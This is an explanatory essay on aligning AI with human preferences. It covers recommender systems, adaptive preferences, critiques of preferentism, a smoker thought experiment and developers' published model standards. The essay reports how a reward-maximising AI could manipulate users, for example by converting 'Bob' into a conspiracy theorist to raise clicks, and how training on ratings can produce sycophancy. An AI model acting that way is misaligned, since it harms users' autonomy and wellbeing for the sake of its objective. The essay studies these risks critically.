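A system that optimises what people choose can change their preferences as well as misread them. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also change them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Someone with moderate and varied interests might click on half of what the algorithm offers, whereas someone obsessed with one subject might click on nearly everything about it. If that change leads to more clicks, training rewards it even if no engineer intended it.

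*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, with Russell as a co-author) gives the example of a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores the first one he sees at −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. After ten steps, it is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An AI that maximises this total will convert Bob, even though the original Bob would never have agreed to it.

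They also prove a more general result for someone whose preferences can change once and can't change back. If the AI can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, because the later gains will eventually outweigh any initial loss.

Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will show clickbait, because the damage to the user's trust comes later. YouTube tried planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

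Another option is for the AI to serve the preferences people had at the start. The original Bob would be safe from such an AI, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then lost interest, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man called Derek whose great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

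Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find a serious flaw in each.

| What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each moment's score, by the person's preferences at that moment | It converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. |
| The whole course of events, by the person's final preferences | It converts Bob immediately, because he will approve afterwards. |
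| The whole course of events, by the person's initial preferences | It locks in whatever Bob wanted at the start, and makes Derek miserable. |
| The score by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping people develop better ones, and can still mislead Derek. |
| Each moment's score, but without altering how preferences would have developed | It may be able to do little or nothing. |
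| The next step's score only | It still shows clickbait, and is less capable. |
| The score by one set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to do the judging, and the AI may still lead the person away from those preferences. |
| Improvements that no version of the person would think worse than the AI doing nothing | In Bob's case, it does nothing. |

Modelling the smoker's bias and serving the corrected preferences is an example of the seventh. The last, which is the paper's own proposal, is the safest against unwanted influence, but it has trouble with Bob because his two possible selves disagree about everything the AI might do.

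Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics doesn't determine whether influence is bad. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest using people's preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helping. They would like recommenders to ask people before changing their preferences, but admit that a recommender could get around this by changing the meta-preferences first.

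### Do real systems do this?

These results describe what an ideal optimiser would do. A deployed recommender might not plan far enough ahead to benefit from converting people, or it might never learn how to do so in training. The evidence that Ashton and Franklin cite for Russell's claim comes from simulations.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence that feeds can change people. In summer 2023, the experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and shifted their political opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on which party they supported or how hostile they felt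 towards the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people's opinions. This seems to be partly because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who had used the algorithm kept following such accounts after leaving it. This may also be why Guess and colleagues, who only switched algorithms off, found no effect on opinions. It also complicates the Twitter audit, because users might have found the accounts in their chronological feeds through the algorithm.

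Feeds can therefore change people's opinions and later choices, but Russell's claim is stronger. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and opinions may have shifted as a side effect. To support Russell, a study would have to show that the changes made people more predictable or more engaged, and that the algorithm had learned to produce them for that reason. His claim is plausible because even a simple algorithm could learn to do this without any concept of persuasion, but neither field experiment establishes it.

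### Would better signals be enough?

Defenders of revealed preferences can reply that the system is tracking the wrong choices. Deleting an app, setting a daily limit or staying away for a month is also a choice, and usually a more considered one than a click. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users decide reflectively whether to visit at all, so a visit shows that the user expects to gain something. It doesn't show how much, because a user who gains 1 per visit and a user who gains 10 would both visit.

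Computer scientists have begun to use such signals. Milli and colleagues describe one system that uses return visits to estimate whether recommendations served people's reflective preferences, and another that counts passive engagement only when it matches what users say they want. Both use behaviour as evidence without treating more engagement as always better.

Users can also try to train the algorithm by refusing recommendations. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who would gain more from one kind of item but spends longer on another once they have started. Suppose they spend an average of 20 minutes on the tempting item and 5 on the better one. An algorithm that maximises time spent will keep offering the tempting item unless they turn it down more than three quarters of the time. With each refusal, the user gives up a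 little enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later, so only sufficiently far-sighted users will make the effort, and the smoker who halves the value of the future is unlikely to be one of them.

Shirali finds that a signal that takes users a little effort to send makes this easier. A button that does nothing except register strong disinterest would let users steer the algorithm while refusing less often. The result is theoretical, but the button would be easy to add, and it addresses the potato chip problem directly by giving the guest a way to ask for the bowl to be moved.

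Asking people is less help when they don't notice the harm. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people who discussed a quarrel with a chatbot that endorsed their side said they were more likely to return to it, so a developer who optimised return visits might well have kept it. Asking them again a month later, when they knew how the quarrel had turned out, might give a different answer. But waiting wouldn't work with Bob, because once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he comes back every day, sets no limits and would say he is glad he was shown the truth.

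## Should an AI aim at preferences at all?

The objections so far have been that an AI might misread people's preferences or change them. Other objections would remain even if it read those preferences perfectly and didn't change them.

### When satisfying a preference seems wrong

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala, India. Only men could move up to more skilled work there, and women earned less for heavier work. Jayamma never protested, because she took this to be how things were. An AI that watched her all that time and served the preferences it saw would have helped her carry bricks, because it would have seen no sign that she wanted a promotion.

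Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting to limited or oppressive circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared this adjustment to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He objected to judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a lack of options may have shaped those wants. Amartya Sen made a similar objection about poverty, and his evidence suggests that asking people doesn't solve the problem. In a survey he cited from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows said their health was poor or indifferent.

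More information might not have changed Jayamma's mind, because she already knew that men did better. But perhaps she had never adapted her preferences, and had wanted a promotion all along but kept quiet because she could have lost her job for complaining. In that case, an AI that understood her situation could serve her preferences by finding her a better job. If she had stopped wanting one, the AI would need a reason other than her preferences to look for one.

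Sen also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for them. He distinguished sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, in which you act because you think something is right, even if it leaves you worse off. Suppose a woman visits a disagreeable uncle every Sunday because she promised her mother she would. An AI that treats her choices as a measure of her welfare will conclude that she enjoys the visits, and may arrange more of them. If it instead measured her welfare correctly and tried to increase it, it would find her excuses to stay at home. She wants to keep her promise, so neither response gives her what she wants.

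Sen's point counts against equating preferences with welfare, but an AI could still aim at preferences if they include commitments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this is technically difficult because reward functions usually score each state or action separately, so they can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise. The Sunday visit gets the same score whether or not anyone promised it, unless the designer included past promises in the description of the state.

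People may want to harm others. Someone might wish, calmly and with full information, to ruin a former partner. Harsanyi excluded such preferences, but an AI that follows him applies a moral test to preferences before counting them, so it no longer aims at preferences alone. Counting the victim's preferences doesn't always rule out the harm. If 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit from watching someone's humiliation and the victim would lose 500, there is still a net gain.

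### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferentism, the view that we can understand human values, rationality and AI alignment in terms of satisfying preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a preference ranking records only the result.

Suppose two diners both prefer the bean burger to the beef burger, one because she objects to killing animals and the other because he is worried about his cholesterol. The restaurant then adds a burger grown from cow cells, which is as fatty as beef but involves no slaughter. The first diner may switch to it, but the second has no reason to. An AI that knows only how they ranked the first two burgers can't predict this difference. It could learn it by observing many more meals, but asking the diners for their reasons would be quicker.

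The diners' reasons involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as cruelty and health, which both describe and evaluate something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each concept, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides. They think large language models could supply approximate versions of these concepts because the models have learned from text how people use the words. This somewhat weakens their objection to current practice, because developers commonly build reward models from language models. But a reward model's single score doesn't show which concepts produced it.

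People also cannot always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better, but still not think they are equally good. Philosophers test for the difference by slightly improving one option. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better choice, yet many people would be as torn as before.

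A utility function can't express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An AI that gave the two options equal utility, with β = 5, would predict that a raise worth 1 unit makes the person emigrate 99% of the time. One remedy is to give each option a range of values. If staying is worth between 40 and 70 and leaving between 50 and 60, the ranges overlap and the AI ranks neither first. The raise moves the range for leaving to 51–61, which still overlaps the range for staying. The AI can then tell the person that the choice is hard and leave it to them.

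Such gaps seem to be real. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference.

Preferences also vary with context. A rater who says which of two answers follows the instructions better is judging one quality of the answers, not what would be best for their own life. Developers could train an AI with a different reward function for each context, but an AI that adds up its rewards across contexts has an incentive to steer people towards those with the highest rewards, for example by persuading users to ask for easier things. Preferences also change over time, sometimes deliberately, as when someone practises an art form in order to appreciate it. Informed preferences can account for changes that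 come from learning new facts, but neither the old taste nor the new one need be better informed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know roughly how they would trade price against quality or time against comfort. If the AI's abilities are also limited, a badly learned reward does limited damage. They also think developers often misdescribe their own methods. Raters usually judge whether answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings are evidence about those standards. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes this use of ratings as evidence from two others, one in which raters extend the designers' judgment and one in which they have the authority to decide how a system should behave.

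*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation. The sample was drawn only from papers citing four influential works, three of which are about training AI on human feedback, so it probably overstates how much the whole field relies on preferences. In about a quarter of cases, the annotators also disagreed on whether a paper defined values. Even so, many of the papers had evidently not addressed the question that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask.

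### The smoker orders a carton

A smoker asks an AI assistant in January to discourage them from smoking, then in March asks it to order a carton of cigarettes. Whether the assistant should place the order depends on its alignment target.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and moral values. An assistant that followed the latest instruction would order the carton. The table applies the last four of these targets, and the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, to the same request.

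| Alignment target | What the assistant would probably do |
|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Order the carton, and perhaps suggest a monthly delivery, because the smoker keeps buying cigarettes |
| Informed preferences | Refuse if it thinks the smoker would still want to quit after calm reflection, and order if it thinks they have reconsidered |
| The user's interests | Refuse and offer nicotine patches, even if the smoker has reconsidered |
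| Moral values | Weigh the smoker's health, their right to choose and anyone else who will breathe the smoke, with a result that depends on whose morality it applies |
| The standards of a good assistant | Mention the January request, ask whether it still stands, and then respect the answer |

The first row again requires someone to decide which choice counts, because the smoker also chose to ask for discouragement. The second row requires a similar decision. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that wanting calm reflection to settle the matter is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge in emotional moments. They add that a weak preference of this kind shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

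Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would ask how the assistant affects the smoker over months. They divide preferences into urges, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, all of which can change. The carton probably serves an urge and the January request a commitment. On their view, the assistant should help the smoker develop in ways they endorse on reflection, without manipulating them. This view explains why a monthly delivery would be worse than a single carton, but applying it still requires a way to tell endorsement from rationalisation.

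The last row follows from what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect of a good assistant. A good assistant, in their view, admits that it doesn't know for certain what someone wants, helps them choose without choosing for them, respects their values while allowing those values to change, and declines to help them harm others. It still has to learn the smoker's preferences, but it aims to meet a standard for how to help rather than to satisfy those preferences.

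Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people affected by an AI should negotiate its standards, and that different systems need different standards. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and writers might get a veto over a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy them. In the smoker's case, people might agree that a request to be discouraged from smoking stays in force for 24 hours after the user tries to cancel it. When people can't negotiate every detail, an AI could follow the rules they would have agreed on.

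This makes the result depend on who takes part and on what terms. Li warns that participation puts the burden on affected groups to explain their values, and could worsen inequality if some groups have less support for doing so. Adaptive preferences make this worse, because someone who has learned to expect little may agree to little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly anticipate the problem by asking for standards that nobody could reasonably reject, which is a stricter test than asking for standards that everyone happens to accept. The kiln's rules would fail the stricter test because Jayamma could reasonably have rejected them, even though she accepted them.

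### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The large developers already publish standards for their assistants. *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, says Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. People should return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it benefits them and not out of compulsion. But when a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should usually put their autonomy first. That suggests Claude should order the carton, perhaps after mentioning January.

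OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its February 2025 version, the assistant should politely push back on requests that run counter to the user's best interests. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. Both companies reject engagement as a target and ask their models to consider more than the latest request. Their approach resembles the good-assistant standard, except that the companies write the rules. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules lets people question how its models treat them, but users do not get to vote on the rules.

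Publishing rules for an AI also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Researchers have begun to apply revealed-preference methods to AI systems to check what the systems pursue. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, to estimate the chance that a patient was ill and then to make a diagnosis or defer. From these answers they inferred how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. All the models struggled to describe this trade-off accurately, or to adopt a different one when told to.

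In economics, *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models an AI whose choices partly follow its user's preferences and partly its own. Suleymanov proves that an observer can generally work out how similar the two sets of preferences are, even from the AI's choices alone. These methods treat choices as evidence of what an AI is pursuing, without assuming that anyone should satisfy its preferences.

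### In defence of preferences

The worry about paternalism applies to every alternative, since someone has to decide what the smoker's interests are, which moral values apply, or what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share some of this worry and warn that a single AI built to serve everyone's combined preferences would probably impose its creators' values.

Nussbaum answered the charge of paternalism by proposing to guarantee people real options and let them decide whether to use them. An AI could tell Jayamma about a kiln that promotes women, and she could ignore it. This is much less intrusive than deciding what she ought to want, though it means showing her something she never looked for. This approach helps less with the smoker, who already knows that not smoking is an option.

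Changing the target doesn't remove the problem of inference either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train assistants on people's judgments of what good assistance is, and those judgments can be mistaken or biased too. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. An assistant trained on their judgments might be sycophantic. Raters who judge other people's quarrels might do better, since they have less reason to want flattery.

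Defenders can also use a broader notion of preference. Russell defines a preference as the choice someone would make after watching films of two complete future lives. Jayamma might pick the life in which she gets promoted, and the woman with the uncle could pick the one in which she keeps her promise. Since the films show everything, nobody needs to extend a ranking from bean burgers to cultured beef. *Position* (2026) opposes aligning AI with aggregated preferences, but its alternative starts from what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which sounds a lot like an informed preference.

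But no AI can show anyone the films, so it has to predict the person's choice, and for that it needs to know their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a ranking of whole histories of the universe would take enormous space to store and give little guidance in a new situation. The films also leave two earlier problems unsolved. A vengeful viewer may choose the life in which the former partner suffers, and someone who has adapted to hardship may still choose the familiar life. Russell's definition answers the objection from commitment fairly well and the objection from thin rankings in principle, but it doesn't answer the others on its own.

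Direct replies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have been narrower. When their preprint appeared, one alignment researcher objected online to their suggestion that AI systems could themselves have incomplete preferences. He argued that such an AI could often do better by committing to a plan in advance, and that it would then act as if its preferences were complete. He thought the other arguments he had read in the paper were strong.

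Pattison (2025) gives a broader defence in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, a draft that preceded his 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*. He argues that developers can improve an AI without a theory of perfect justice by comparing answers, reducing obvious harms and continuing to revise, much as Sen recommended for political reform. Aiming at an ideal can even mislead. An ideal assistant might know the smoker so well that it never had to ask about January, but an ordinary assistant that copied it by not asking would be worse.

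Pattison's argument is a good reason to keep collecting ratings while people argue about values. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't ask for a theory of perfect justice either, and the harms Pattison wants to reduce, such as hate speech, count as harms by some standard other than what raters like. His argument supports preferences more as a method of improvement than as a target.

Markets may favour preferences whatever philosophers conclude. A company that sells an assistant has to offer something customers want, and smokers who want to quit could choose one that holds them to their promises. Competition would then let people choose how much paternalism they get instead of having it imposed on them. But a smoker who subscribes to a strict assistant can later cancel and switch to a rival that will order cigarettes without objecting. A company that adopts a stricter standard alone may lose such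 customers, so it has a reason to want its competitors bound by the same rule.
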